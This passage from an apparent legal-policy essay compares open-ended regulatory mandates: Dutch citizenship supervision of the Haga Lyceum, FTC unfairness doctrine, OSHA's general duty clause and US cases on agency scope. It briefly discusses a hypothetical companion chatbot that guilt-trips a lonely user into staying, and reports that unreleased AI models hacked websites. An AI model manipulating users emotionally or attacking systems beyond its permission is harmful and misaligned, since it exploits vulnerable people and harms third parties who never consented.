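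The inspectorate still needed something it could inspect. Braun and Welp (2024), in *Goed toezicht vanuit maatschappelijk perspectief* ("Good supervision from a societal perspective"), describe how it translates the law into standards of educational quality, with input from schools. They also report that the Education Council, an advisory body, objects that the inspectorate relies on one dominant view of education, the scientific and secular one.

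The open wording of the citizenship duty caused trouble early on. The inspectorate judged that As-Siddieq, an Islamic primary school in Amsterdam, was doing too little about citizenship, and the ministry imposed a funding sanction. In 2011 the Council of State ruled against the ministry on the citizenship point because the statute gave too little basis for such detailed demands. Members of the Tweede Kamer later reminded the government that the Council had found that the national curriculum targets could not count as an elaboration of the duty, since the duty provided no basis for them. The inspectorate could still tell schools what good citizenship education looked like, but the ministry could not punish a school for falling short of it.

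### The Cornelius Haga Lyceum

The Cornelius Haga Lyceum is an Islamic secondary school in Amsterdam. The Dutch education inspectorate (Inspectie van het Onderwijs) began a routine inspection there in October 2018. It was about to finalise its draft report in January 2019 when the intelligence service, the AIVD, passed on serious allegations about the school and its board. The inspectorate then widened the inquiry and finished a much harsher report on 29 May 2019.

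Ministerie van OCW's *Aanwijzing* (2019), the formal direction that the education ministry sent to the board that September, sets out the inspectors' findings. The school gave some citizenship lessons but did not adapt them to its pupils' circumstances. The inspectors expected it to do so because pupils in a big city may meet discrimination, or people who reject democracy or the equality of men and women. The board also let people into the school who, according to the AIVD, spread ideas hostile to democracy and integration. The director replied that he rejected salafism, a strict current in Islam, but that everyone was welcome. The inspectors objected that the board had taken no measures to protect pupils from these people's influence.

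They also found problems unrelated to values. The two members of the general board, who were supposed to supervise the director, came from his network, never met without him, and took every decision unanimously. The director had also spent money in ways the funding rules did not allow.

A minister can give a school board a direction only for mismanagement, and a poor citizenship lesson is not mismanagement. The ministry relied on four forms of mismanagement. Three were about money: financial mismanagement, unjust enrichment, and unlawful conduct for financial gain. The fourth was serious neglect of the measures needed to safeguard the quality of education, and the ministry used the citizenship findings to support this ground. It argued that a board that breached the citizenship duty also breached its general duty to look after quality, and that this amounted to serious neglect. The law also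 required a danger to the quality of the whole system of secondary education. The ministry argued that this danger existed because the public must be able to trust that no Dutch school exposes pupils to such influences.

The ministry also read the citizenship duty very widely, applying it to breaks, the playground and volunteers as well as lessons. It blamed the director for refusing to distance himself from certain people, and the remedy was to replace the board.

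In July 2019 the board tried to stop the inspectorate from publishing its report. The minister, Arie Slob, told the Tweede Kamer that the court had refused, holding that the inspectorate could reasonably have reached its conclusions and that publication served the public interest. In November the Council of State ruled that Slob had broken his ministry's own rules by trying to cut the school's funding at once instead of over six months, according to DutchNews.nl's *Court blocks education minister from sacking board of Islamic school* (2020).

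The Amsterdam district court ruled on the direction itself on 20 January 2020, and Slob summarised the ruling the same day in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Basis- en Voortgezet Onderwijs en Media* (2020). The court accepted that the school had room for people with anti-democratic and anti-integrationist ideas, but held that the board had not breached the citizenship duty by admitting them. It also found unlawful spending that amounted to unjust enrichment and therefore to mismanagement. However, it considered a direction too heavy a measure and ruled in the board's favour.

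Both sides appealed, but Slob later withdrew. The board continued because it wanted the finding of mismanagement overturned, and on 19 October 2022 the Council of State agreed with the board. In *Vragen van het lid Van Baarle* (Van Baarle and Wiersma, 2022), Stephan van Baarle, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would apologise. Dennis Wiersma, Slob's successor, refused. He pointed out that the Council had confirmed that some of the spending was unlawful. It had held only that this was not the kind of unlawful conduct the law counts as mismanagement, and that there was no unjust enrichment because the money had been repaid.

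Wiersma acknowledged in his answers that he had told the Council of State at the hearing that the unlawful spending alone would not have led to a finding of mismanagement. So the case for replacing the board had depended on the other findings, and the district court had already rejected the one about admitting people with anti-democratic ideas. The Council did not reverse that part. Its 2022 ruling was about money, although people sometimes cite it as if it had cleared the school's citizenship education.

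### New rules and a new finding

Slob responded to the January 2020 ruling by arguing for a clearer law. Parliament was already considering a bill, and members of the Tweede Kamer had asked whether it would be enough to put a board like the Haga Lyceum's in breach. Since August 2021 schools have had to promote citizenship in a purposeful and coherent way. They must teach knowledge of and respect for the basic values of the democratic constitutional state, and the board must maintain a school culture consistent with them. Because the law now mentions school culture, a minister has a better argument about playgrounds and visitors than under the old text, but a court would still have to decide whether admitting someone with objectionable ideas violates it.

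A second bill went further. The version that reached the Tweede Kamer in 2021 treated structural breaches of the citizenship duty with serious consequences as a form of mismanagement in themselves. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had objected (Raad van State, 2021). It noted that the government was relying on two incidents, one of them involving the Haga Lyceum, and had not evaluated its existing powers. Hardly any situation in ten years had called for a direction. The Council also insisted that a direction must be based on a breach of a statutory requirement, both because of the freedom of education and because the state may impose sanctions only for offences described in law.

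The government reasonably replied that in some earlier cases the ministry or the inspectorate had solved the problem only because the school board was willing to follow informal instructions. Pupils at a school with an unwilling board would have been left with the problem.

*Uitkomsten onderzoek bestuurlijk handelen SIO* (Tielen, 2026), a letter from the state secretary for education, reports that on 18 June 2026 the inspectorate again found mismanagement at the Haga Lyceum, this time because the board had long and seriously failed to safeguard the quality of teaching. Nieuws.nl's *Tielen wil verbeteringen afdwingen bij bestuur Haga Lyceum* (2026) gives the pass rate in the school's mavo stream, a mid-level secondary track, as 35 to 37% in the last three school years, against a national average of 92%. The board objected that the inspectorate had left out some improvements, including better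 exam results in the latest year.

On 26 October 2026 Tielen issued a new direction requiring the board to draw up an improvement plan, add two members and report to the ministry every four weeks. Members of parliament had asked her to stop the funding and close the school, but she had explained in a written reply in August that the strict legal conditions for ending the funding had not been met (Tielen, 2026, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Tielen*).

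The school's poor teaching is weaker evidence than it looks that the inspectorate was right about the school in 2019 and that the judges protected a bad board. Wiersma had already made a version of this argument in 2022, when all three of the school's departments had the grade "very weak". But replacing the board might not have fixed the teaching. Slob told the Tweede Kamer in November 2020 that the school had got a new executive director and a new general board member that year after an internal conflict, and the teaching was still poor six years later. The new finding also concerns things like exam results, which an inspector can establish without judging anyone's ideas.

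### What changes when a sanction follows

The 2019 inspection report is a useful comparison because judges reviewed it twice, using different tests. When the only consequence was publication, the court asked whether the inspectorate could reasonably have reached its conclusions, and the inspectorate's view of citizenship passed that test. When the consequence was the removal of the board, judges asked in another ruling whether the law forbade what the board had done and whether the measure was proportionate. The inspectorate's view did not meet this stricter test.

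This suggests that an inspectorate can publish a demanding standard as long as the institution remains free to disagree, but that a minister who wants to enforce it needs a legal text with roughly the same requirements. A school board can respond to a report by changing its lessons, arguing with the inspectors or ignoring them. It doesn't have those options when it is directed to resign, and it should have been able to know in advance that it risked such a direction.

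It also matters who is being inspected. The prisons inspectorate applies human rights standards to the state, which has agreed to many of them and holds prisoners against their will. The education inspectorate was applying the values of a democratic society to a private foundation with constitutional rights of its own. A prison governor cannot object to an expectation on grounds of religious freedom. Giving the prisons inspectorate binding power would therefore raise fewer objections of principle, but it would raise a practical one, because inspectors who could order single cells for everyone would be deciding how many prisons the country has to build.

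A sanction also has advantages, because it gives the other side a reason to go to court, and the ruling can show the legislature what is wrong with the law. The Dutch citizenship duty is clearer today partly because it was tested in court, which the standard of ten hours out of the cell never has been. But the litigation was a heavy burden on the school. Slob himself wrote in November 2020 that its board had spent much time and energy on legal proceedings over the past year, and that its attention should go to good teaching.

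### The Dutch debate: compliance or the public interest

Dutch supervisors have been arguing for 25 years about whether they should check compliance with rules or serve a wider public interest. Braun and Welp trace the argument to two official committees, in 2001 and 2005. The 2005 committee said supervision existed mainly to help ministers carry out policy, but also had a growing "societal function", which included helping to solve problems in society. In 2013 the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), a government think tank, favoured the public interest. It wanted supervisors to look for new risks and raise them in public, even where no rule covered them.

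Disasters have greatly strengthened this view. After each one, de Vries writes, supervisors face three questions attributed to a former head of the AFM: why weren't you there, why did you see nothing, and why did you do nothing? Nobody accepts "It was not my task" as an answer any more. After the high-speed Fyra trains failed, a parliamentary inquiry judged the transport inspectorate's supervision too minimal, given its general responsibility for railway safety. The childcare benefits affair led to the further idea that supervisors should act as a counterweight within the state, and in 2022 the government set up a new inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs.

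In a reply to the WRR that de Vries discusses, the legal scholars Annetje Ottow and Madeleine de Cock Buning say they think this overlooks half of what public law is for. Law helps the government achieve its aims, but it also protects people from the government. They argue that a supervisor owes its authority to the legal limits on what it can do, so it must accept those limits even when they are inconvenient.

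De Vries accepts much of this but does not want to return to box-ticking, because no legislature can foresee every risk. She would like the legislature to write more general clauses. As-Siddieq shows the limit of that solution, because the citizenship duty was so open that it could not support the sanction.

The WRR's proposal looks strongest where it asks supervisors to investigate and warn, while Ottow and De Cock Buning's objection has most force when a supervisor makes a binding decision. Many disputes fall in between. In early 2024, for example, the head of the Dutch labour inspectorate said on television that the government should change its scheme for highly skilled migrants. He was drawing on his inspectors' experience and his statement bound nobody, but he was also taking a position on migration policy.

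Even a supervisor that only warns has to decide whose interests to put first. Henk Don, then a board member of the Dutch competition authority, raised this problem in 2011. The authority later gave competition and sustainability as an example of public interests that can conflict. At the Haga Lyceum, protecting pupils from certain ideas conflicted with a religious community's freedom to run its own school. The inspectors could not resolve this conflict by appealing to the public interest, because both aims were part of that interest.

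## Broad legal bans on unfair or unsafe conduct

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a ban at least as open-ended as the Dutch citizenship duty. Congress never listed the practices it had in mind, but the FTC can investigate companies under this clause and obtain binding orders against them, and companies pay millions of dollars for breaking it.

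When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it considered listing the unfair practices to be banned. Averitt (2024), in *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement*, recounts that senators gave up the idea because businesses could always invent another unfair practice after the law had named twenty. They let the new commission define unfairness, subject to court review. To offset this broad power, they gave it mild remedies, mainly orders about future conduct. The original Act covered only unfair methods of competition. In 1938 Congress added unfair or deceptive practices so that the FTC could protect consumers directly.

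### The 1964 criteria

For a quarter of a century the FTC hardly distinguished unfairness from deception. Then in 1964 it adopted a rule on health warnings for cigarettes and explained how it would recognise an unfair practice. It would ask three questions:

1. Does the practice offend public policy, as found in statutes, court decisions or elsewhere, even if nobody has previously considered it unlawful?
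2. Is it "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous"?
3. Does it cause substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses?

The Supreme Court considered these criteria in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972). Sperry & Hutchinson issued trading stamps, which shoppers exchanged for goods, and it had tried to stop other businesses from dealing in them. It argued that the FTC could act only against conduct that violated the letter or spirit of the antitrust laws. The Court disagreed, writing that the FTC, "like a court of equity, considers public values" beyond those laws, and it quoted the 1964 criteria with apparent approval. The FTC still lost because it had not defended its order against the company on that basis.

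J. Howard Beales, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, calls these remarks dicta, comments that did not decide the case. He complains that the Court did not explain how to weigh the criteria and suggested that meeting just one might be enough. On that reading, the FTC could forbid a practice because it was immoral, without showing that it hurt anyone.

### Children's advertising and the reaction in Congress

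In 1978 the FTC proposed to restrict television advertising to children. The options its staff offered included banning all advertising on programmes aimed at children under eight, and banning advertisements for the sugary foods most likely to cause tooth decay on programmes aimed at children under twelve. Mnookin and Foote (1980), in *The "kid vid" crusade*, note that the FTC relied mainly on unfairness, for which there were few precedents, rather than on deception. They quote its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, as saying that "setting legal theory aside", the FTC had become involved because of a conviction that advertising to children was inherently unfair.

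The *Washington Post* wrote in an editorial that the plan would turn the FTC into a "great national nanny". In *The Wages of Zealotry*, an article from early 1980, Gellhorn pointed out that more than 90% of children's viewing took place outside the weekend hours reserved for children's programmes. A narrow ban would therefore miss most of the advertising children saw, while an effective one would affect most television advertising. He also doubted that truthful advertising for a product not harmful in itself could be unfair.

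Congress once refused to fund the FTC, forcing it to close for several days. In May 1980 it passed a law that barred the FTC from basing new advertising rules on unfairness. The law also let the two houses of Congress veto FTC rules, until the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in 1983. The FTC abandoned the children's advertising proposal in 1981.

Meanwhile, two senators had asked the FTC to explain what it meant by unfairness. All five commissioners, including Pertschuk, signed a policy statement in reply in December 1980. The statement made consumer injury the main criterion and dropped the test of whether conduct was immoral or unethical. The FTC explained that it had never relied on that test alone, and that such conduct almost always injured consumers or violated public policy anyway. Where the FTC relied heavily on public policy, the policy would have to be clear, widely shared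 and found in formal sources such as statutes and court decisions, not in a general sense of national values.

Congress wrote most of this into the Act in 1994. A practice is now unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC may consider established public policies as evidence but may not make them the primary basis for its decision.

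Two cases from the 1980s show how the test works. International Harvester sold tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver, without properly warning its customers. The accident rate was below 0.001%, but the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost very little, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger. The FTC found the company's failure to give a proper warning unfair, though not deceptive. In the other case, the pest control company Orkin promised customers a fixed annual fee for life and then raised it on 207,000 contracts. Each customer lost only about seven dollars a year, but the company took in more than $7.5 million.

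The test still lets the FTC act where no specific rule applies, as with fuel spray, but it limits the reasons the FTC can give. Averitt, who sees the clause as a way to protect markets, writes that it is not a general power to do good and does not let the FTC condemn racial injustice as unfair. Courts have since considered a similar question about the consumer finance bureau, which tried to treat discrimination as an unfair practice.

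### Overreach or a business campaign?

Beales argues that the FTC overreached in the 1970s by proposing rules that could rest entirely on the commissioners' personal values, without asking what consumers would lose. In his account, the FTC learned to weigh costs and benefits after elected representatives objected.

In *The Folklore of Unfairness*, Herrine (2021) disputes this account. In an interview (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of FTC Unfairness Authority Conference Call with Luke Herrine*, 2022), he said that the polls he had seen showed support for the children's advertising proposal and that most public comments were favourable. He added that businesses, which had only recently learned to lobby together, made the proposal their main target. He thinks the commissioners wrote the 1980 statement to defend what they were already doing, and that the Reagan administration's appointees later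 reinterpreted it as a commitment to free-market economics.

Pertschuk's own account, the lecture *Stoning the National Nanny* (Pertschuk, 1981), supports much of this. He cites a newspaper report that the affected industries had raised $16 million to fight the proposal, and says a lobbyist told him of a meeting with representatives of 32 companies and associations. He also admits that he was wrong to expect few politicians to side with "junk food" advertisers against children, and that he neglected the members of Congress who controlled his budget. He calls the "national nanny" charge at least arguable.

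Beales's version does not explain why Congress also attacked a proposed rule requiring funeral directors to disclose their prices. Even Gellhorn, a severe critic, thought the FTC had solid evidence of widespread abuses in that trade. One sympathetic congressman told Pertschuk that he could not help because his campaign treasurer was a leading funeral director. The attack on this rule seems to reflect the influence of a well-connected trade much more than an effort by voters to correct an agency.

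Herrine's version has a weakness too, because Gellhorn observed that the agencies for workplace and product safety had faced similar hostility and survived more or less intact. He thought the harm to the FTC would have been less severe, though still serious, if it had not staked so much on children's advertising. Nobody can test that, but it is plausible that businesses funded and organised the opposition and that the FTC's own actions gave them their best argument.

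Congress's correction of the FTC also reflected a change in Congress itself. According to LPE Project's *Historicizing Consumer Protection*, Congress spent most of the 1970s complaining that the FTC was too timid, and the children's advertising proposal was a response to that pressure. Pertschuk describes how the committee that oversaw him then lost its consumer-minded majority through deaths, retirements and elections. A supervisor that reads a contested value into a general clause may start with the legislature's support and lose it before finishing the rule.

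### An app that pleads with its users

A companion chatbot that tells a lonely fifty-year-old man it will be sad without him would be a fairly easy case under the FTC's 1964 criteria for unfairness. The agency's lawyers could argue that such messages offend public policy, because courts have long set aside contracts obtained through undue influence and several states restrict such tactics when the user is a minor. They could show that the conduct is unethical by producing the messages and perhaps an internal memo telling designers to make users feel guilty about leaving. If meeting one criterion is enough, they would not have to prove that the man lost anything.

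They would need to show much more under the 1994 test, beginning with substantial injury. Most people would object that he no longer calls his friends, but that harm may not count, since the FTC accepted in 1980 that emotional and other subjective harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A documented decline in his health or a financial loss would be better evidence. Suppose the app costs $20 a month and has 200,000 subscribers, and the company's own experiments show that the pleading makes 5% of them stay an extra month. Those 10,000 people would lose $200,000 in total, and the FTC could rely on a small loss to many people, as it did against Orkin.

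The company would answer that the man could have avoided the loss by deleting the app. The FTC would have to show that the messages work on people who have already decided to leave, or that the company aims them at users it knows are especially lonely. One precedent is its action against the Arthur Murray dance studios, which a court upheld in 1972. The studios' salesmen worked in teams and would not let a customer leave the room until he had signed a contract. The analogy is imperfect because the man is not physically confined. The 1980 statement also mentions sellers who exert undue influence on vulnerable buyers, such as seriously ill cancer patients.

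Finally, the FTC would have to weigh the benefits. Many users may feel less lonely because of the chatbot, which would seriously weaken a case against the whole product. A case against only the pleading messages would be easier, because the FTC could compare users who received them with users who did not, and removing them would cost the company little apart from the revenue they bring in.

State laws would help less than under the old criteria, because they could support the evidence of injury but could not be the main reason for the decision. They might even help the company, which could argue that legislatures protected minors and deliberately left adults free to choose.

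The 1964 criteria thus let the FTC act on evidence that any user could supply, while the 1994 test requires data that are mostly on the company's servers. Virginia's technology commission found little public evidence of this kind, so the FTC would probably need to compel the company to hand over its experimental data before bringing a case. The stricter test makes it harder to punish a company for offending the commissioners' taste, but it also delays action against a new product until someone has measured the harm.

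### Unfairness claims against AI products in 2025 and 2026

In September 2024 the FTC brought an unfairness claim against Rytr over the review generator in its AI writing assistant, alleging that subscribers could use it to produce thousands of false customer reviews. Rytr agreed to an order that barred it from offering any review-writing service. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* explains that they applied the three-part test and doubted that the FTC's claim met it. They objected that the complaint alleged only potential injury.

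Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside. It concluded in its *Rytr Order* that the service had not violated Section 5 and that the ban brought consumers no benefit. It was also following the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, under which it was to review past orders and seek to change or drop those that unduly burdened AI innovation.

The legal argument was serious, and Ferguson had made it before the plan existed. The Act covers injury that is likely, so the FTC does not have to wait for victims. But the possibility that somebody will misuse a general writing tool is weak evidence that injury is likely. Still, Rytr had accepted the order, and the FTC might never have reopened the case without the White House's instruction.

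The FTC's recent AI cases have mostly concerned deception. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the agency has reduced enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about them. It acted against Workado for exaggerating the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text, and against Air AI for making unsupported claims about how much its customers would earn. The FTC still pursues unfair conduct as well. In *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), the head of its consumer protection bureau, cites a $5 million settlement with the payment company Paddle over unfair payment processing.

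This approach does little for the lonely man, because a company can exploit his loneliness without lying about its product. A chatbot's claim that it missed him may be false, but if the company makes clear that he is talking to software, the FTC would have trouble proving deception.

Bans on deception can also be used to enforce contested values. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy stating that AI companies may be deceiving consumers if they steer a chatbot's answers towards objectives that users do not expect. It reasoned that people expect a chatbot to aim for accuracy. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that such steering could include training a chatbot to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. A company could protect itself with a clear and prominent disclosure.

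Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal with the children's advertising episode. It objects that the FTC did not identify any deceived consumers and that a developer's choices about a chatbot's answers are editorial decisions protected by the constitutional right to free speech. In 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the content of the news.

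According to Beales, the FTC must weigh a practice's benefits in an unfairness case but may assume there are none in a deception case. He warned that an FTC too reluctant to use unfairness would stretch deception to cover conduct that does not fit. Safeguards against discrimination plainly benefit some users, but his account suggests that the FTC would have no reason to count those benefits in a deception case. The limits that Congress placed on unfairness in 1994 do not prevent this.

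The FTC may yet use unfairness against the largest AI companies, though so far it has only asked for evidence. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and that the FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. Some of the incidents involved unreleased models that hacked websites. The owners of those websites had not chosen to use the models, so they could hardly have avoided the injury. But the FTC would have to show that the owners count as consumers and that the injury was substantial.

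### The general duty clause on workplace safety

American workplace law contains a general clause that is based on danger instead of fairness. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, uses this general duty clause when none of its specific standards covers a hazard. It must prove four things:

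- A hazard existed in the workplace, and employees were exposed to it.
- The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
- The hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
- A feasible measure would have eliminated the hazard or materially reduced it.

OSHA had no standard for working with killer whales when one of them, Tilikum, killed the trainer Dawn Brancheau at SeaWorld in Orlando in February 2010. The agency cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause, and the company fought the case to a federal appeals court. SeaWorld argued that its training and safety procedures already controlled the risk, and that close contact with the whales was essential to its business.

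In April 2014 the court upheld the citation by two votes to one. SeaWorld's incident reports and its special precautions for Tilikum helped show that it had recognised the hazard. Barriers and minimum distances were feasible, since the company had introduced them itself after Brancheau's death. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He argued that the Labor Department had no authority to remove risks intrinsic to a sport or a show, any more than it could forbid tackling in American football. He thought Congress or the states should decide whether to protect willing performers from such risks.

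The recognition requirement gives employers some warning, because OSHA cannot punish them for a danger that neither they nor their industry knew about. A similar clause for AI companies would suit some AI risks quite well, since the companies' internal safety tests could serve as evidence, as SeaWorld's incident reports did. But a company that expected this might test less, or write less down, unless the law also required it to test. The existing clause would not help the lonely man, because it protects only employees.

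The general duty clause can also be hard to enforce when the danger is a matter of degree. OSHA has no national heat standard, for example, and relies on the clause when workers collapse in hot weather. In 2019 the independent commission that reviews OSHA's citations threw out one against A.H. Sturgill Roofing, an Ohio company whose temporary worker had died after collapsing on a roof. The commission found that the Labor Department had not proved that the heat that day was a hazard under the clause.

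In 2001 Congress repealed a new OSHA standard on injuries from repetitive movements and heavy lifting, but OSHA continued to cite employers for such injuries under the general duty clause, including Amazon at several warehouses. Amazon settled in December 2024, agreeing to pay $145,000 and take measures against these injuries across the company. Congress had repealed a detailed standard for all employers but left the general duty in place, and OSHA still had to prove the hazard at each warehouse, so the citations did not bring back what elected representatives had rejected.

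In July 2025 OSHA proposed to narrow the clause, citing Kavanaugh's dissent. Under the proposal, the clause would no longer apply to hazards that are inseparable from the core of certain professional activities, such as live entertainment, animal performances and motor racing, if the employer had made reasonable efforts to control them without fundamentally changing the activity. OSHA could still cite a park like SeaWorld for neglecting a precaution that would leave the show essentially the same, but the park would have a much better defence if the only effective precaution was to keep trainers out of the water.

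## How courts decide whether a mandate covers an unwritten value

In 1969 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, forbade broadcasters to discriminate in hiring. Three years later the Federal Power Commission (FPC), which regulated electricity and natural gas companies, refused to adopt a similar rule. Neither commission's statute mentioned employment discrimination, though both used the phrase "public interest". The commissions disagreed about whether that phrase, or the Constitution, gave them authority to act against such discrimination.

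### Two commissions and one constitution

The US constitution's guarantee of equal protection of the laws binds governments, not private employers. FCC officials made the broad argument that the government was still partly responsible if a station turned away black applicants, because the station could broadcast only if the government granted it a frequency and kept everyone else off it. The FCC concluded that licensing such a station would not serve the public interest. It also required stations to set up equal employment programmes.

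In *Race, Sex, and Rulemaking*, Lee (2010) uses the history of the two commissions to describe what she calls administrative constitutionalism, in which administrators interpret and implement the constitution. Officials mostly do this where the courts have set no clear rule, by extending or narrowing what judges have said in other cases. Sometimes they go further and ignore a relevant precedent, or obey a judgment without accepting its principle. In Lee's account, the FPC was also interpreting the constitution when it turned down the proposed rule, because it relied on its own, narrower understanding of equal protection.

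In the mid-1970s the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a federal body that reports on discrimination, called the position of the FPC and three other agencies "neither legally nor morally justifiable". But it also found that the FCC enforced its own rules very poorly, so the FPC and FCC may have differed less in practice than in stated policy.

Critics of administrative constitutionalism object that an agency with a single mission is a poor judge of a constitution that protects many interests. Its staff usually believe in the mission, a wider mandate can bring a larger budget, and few people there are responsible for protecting competing rights. An agency that fights discrimination may therefore give too little weight to free speech or religious freedom. Critics add that courts never review much of what agencies do, especially when they issue informal guidance instead of formal rules.

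Defenders such as the legal scholar Gillian Metzger answer that agencies know their field and can address constitutional concerns within it with less disruption than a court would cause. Judges also review only a small share of official decisions, so officials who left the constitution to the judges would mostly ignore it. The history doesn't clearly support either side. Some agencies extended rights before the courts did, while others used the same freedom to entrench racial segregation.

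The FCC's action is easier to defend than most, and even some critics accept it, because the agency had given each station a monopoly over its frequency. An AI supervisor could seldom make this argument, because a company can usually launch a companion chatbot without any comparable grant from the government.

In *Doré v Barreau du Québec* (2012), a lawyer challenged his professional body's decision to discipline him for an insulting letter to a judge. Canada's Supreme Court held that officials who use a discretionary power must balance constitutional values, such as free expression, against the aims of their statute. This duty applies only to powers that officials already have.

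### The purpose test in *NAACP v. FPC*

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and several other groups petitioned the Federal Power Commission (FPC) for a rule that would require regulated companies to adopt affirmative action programmes and let employees bring discrimination complaints to the FPC. The FPC refused to issue it. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court began by agreeing that ending discrimination was an important national goal and that Congress could have given the FPC a part in it. The Court therefore had to decide only whether Congress had done so.

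The NAACP's broad argument was that the FPC had to advance the public interest, and that ending discrimination was in the public interest. The justices rejected this, holding that the words "public interest" in a regulatory statute are "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare" but take their meaning from the statute's purposes. The main purpose of the power and gas acts was a plentiful supply of energy at reasonable prices. The NAACP could point to nothing in the acts or their history that connected them with employment discrimination.

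A narrower argument succeeded because the FPC had to set "just and reasonable" prices, which meant keeping illegal and unnecessary costs out of customers' bills. For example, if a court orders a gas company to give $2 million in back pay to workers it refused to promote because of their race, the company will have paid twice for the same work. The FPC must not let it recover the $2 million from its customers.

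This applied only to costs that a court or a competent agency had calculated or could calculate. Justice Lewis Powell added in a concurring opinion that nobody could calculate how much a company lost because discrimination had demoralised its minority staff.

The FPC could therefore act on discrimination to the extent that it made energy more expensive. This is a strange way to treat a moral wrong, but it gave the FPC a duty that it could carry out and a court could check.

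Whether a mandate covers an unwritten value depends on how judges describe the statute's purpose. In a footnote, the justices wrote that the FCC's employment rules could be justified by its duty to ensure that programmes reflected the tastes and viewpoints of minority groups. Nobody had argued that an energy company needed a diverse staff to supply cheap gas. The justices did not decide whether the constitution required either commission to act, so they left the FCC officials' bolder constitutional argument unresolved.

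In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC's employment rules violated the Constitution because they pressed broadcast stations to take race into account, which denied job applicants equal protection. The FCC revised the rules. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Harold W. Furchtgott-Roth*, one of its commissioners objected that the new version had some of the same faults, and in 2001 the appeals court struck down the revised rules too.

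More recently, the FCC tried to make broadcasters with five or more employees disclose the race and sex of their staff in reports that would be published. Pacific Legal Foundation, a campaign group that challenged the requirement, describes it in *Federal lawsuit challenged agency's illegal rulemaking* as a disguised way of pressing stations to hire by race and sex. In May 2025 another appeals court set the requirement aside, holding that the FCC's general duty to serve the public interest did not give it the power to demand the data.

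### Major questions and the end of deference

American courts have become stricter since 1976. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must point to clear permission from Congress. A broad word or a plausible argument from the statute's purpose is not enough. The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about emissions from power plants, but had already reasoned this way during the pandemic.

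A 1944 law lets the government take measures, such as fumigation and pest extermination, to stop disease from spreading between states. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, banned many evictions because it reasoned that evicted tenants would move in with other people and spread COVID-19. This argument followed from the law's purpose, but the Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021, asking whether the same reasoning would also let the agency order free grocery deliveries to the sick.

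In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a rule from OSHA, the workplace safety agency, that required large employers to have their staff either vaccinated or given a weekly test. The rule covered about 84 million workers. The majority held that OSHA's statute covered dangers at work, and that people could catch the virus anywhere.

In a 2023 opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett defended the doctrine as common sense. She imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them to an amusement park in another town and stays the night, she has done what the words allowed but not what the parent meant. Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in the power plant case, objected that Congress chooses broad words because it knows it cannot foresee every problem, and that the doctrine lets judges disregard that choice.

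Barrett's example is persuasive for extreme cases, but most cases are not extreme, and the Court has never specified how important a question must be to count as major. If the regulator that licenses online health services to protect users' wellbeing banned companion chatbots outright, a court would probably find that the ban exceeded its mandate, like the trip to the amusement park. But the regulator could not know beforehand how a court would rule on a daily time limit for all adults.

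The other change is that American judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. From 1984, under a precedent called *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reading of such a statute if it was reasonable, even when the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this deference in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case brought by fishing companies that did not want to pay for observers on their boats.

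The Court accepted that Congress may still give an agency discretion through general clauses, such as those containing the word "reasonable" or "appropriate". Judges then decide how far the discretion extends and whether the agency gave good reasons for using it.

The loss of deference also affects agencies that want to do less. Chief Justice Warren Burger, concurring in the 1976 case, thought the FPC's refusal was a reasonable decision for it to make. A judge today would have to decide independently whether the FPC had the power. If OSHA adopts its proposal to narrow the general duty clause, a court will not have to accept the narrower reading just because it comes from OSHA.

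### Discrimination as an unfair practice

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises banks and other financial companies, and its statute forbids unfair practices, using nearly the same injury test as the FTC's. In March 2022 the CFPB announced it would treat discrimination as unfair (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Fifth Circuit Agrees to Dismiss CFPB's UDAAP Examination Manual Appeal*, 2025). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already forbade discrimination in lending but not in other services, so the CFPB could not use it against a bank that refused to open savings accounts for members of a religious minority. The bureau reasoned that such a refusal injures people who cannot avoid it and benefits nobody, so it meets the test for unfairness.

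The CFPB made the change in its examination manual, which lists what its staff should look for when they inspect a company. The manual does not impose fines, but a bank that knows what inspectors will ask has a strong reason to comply.

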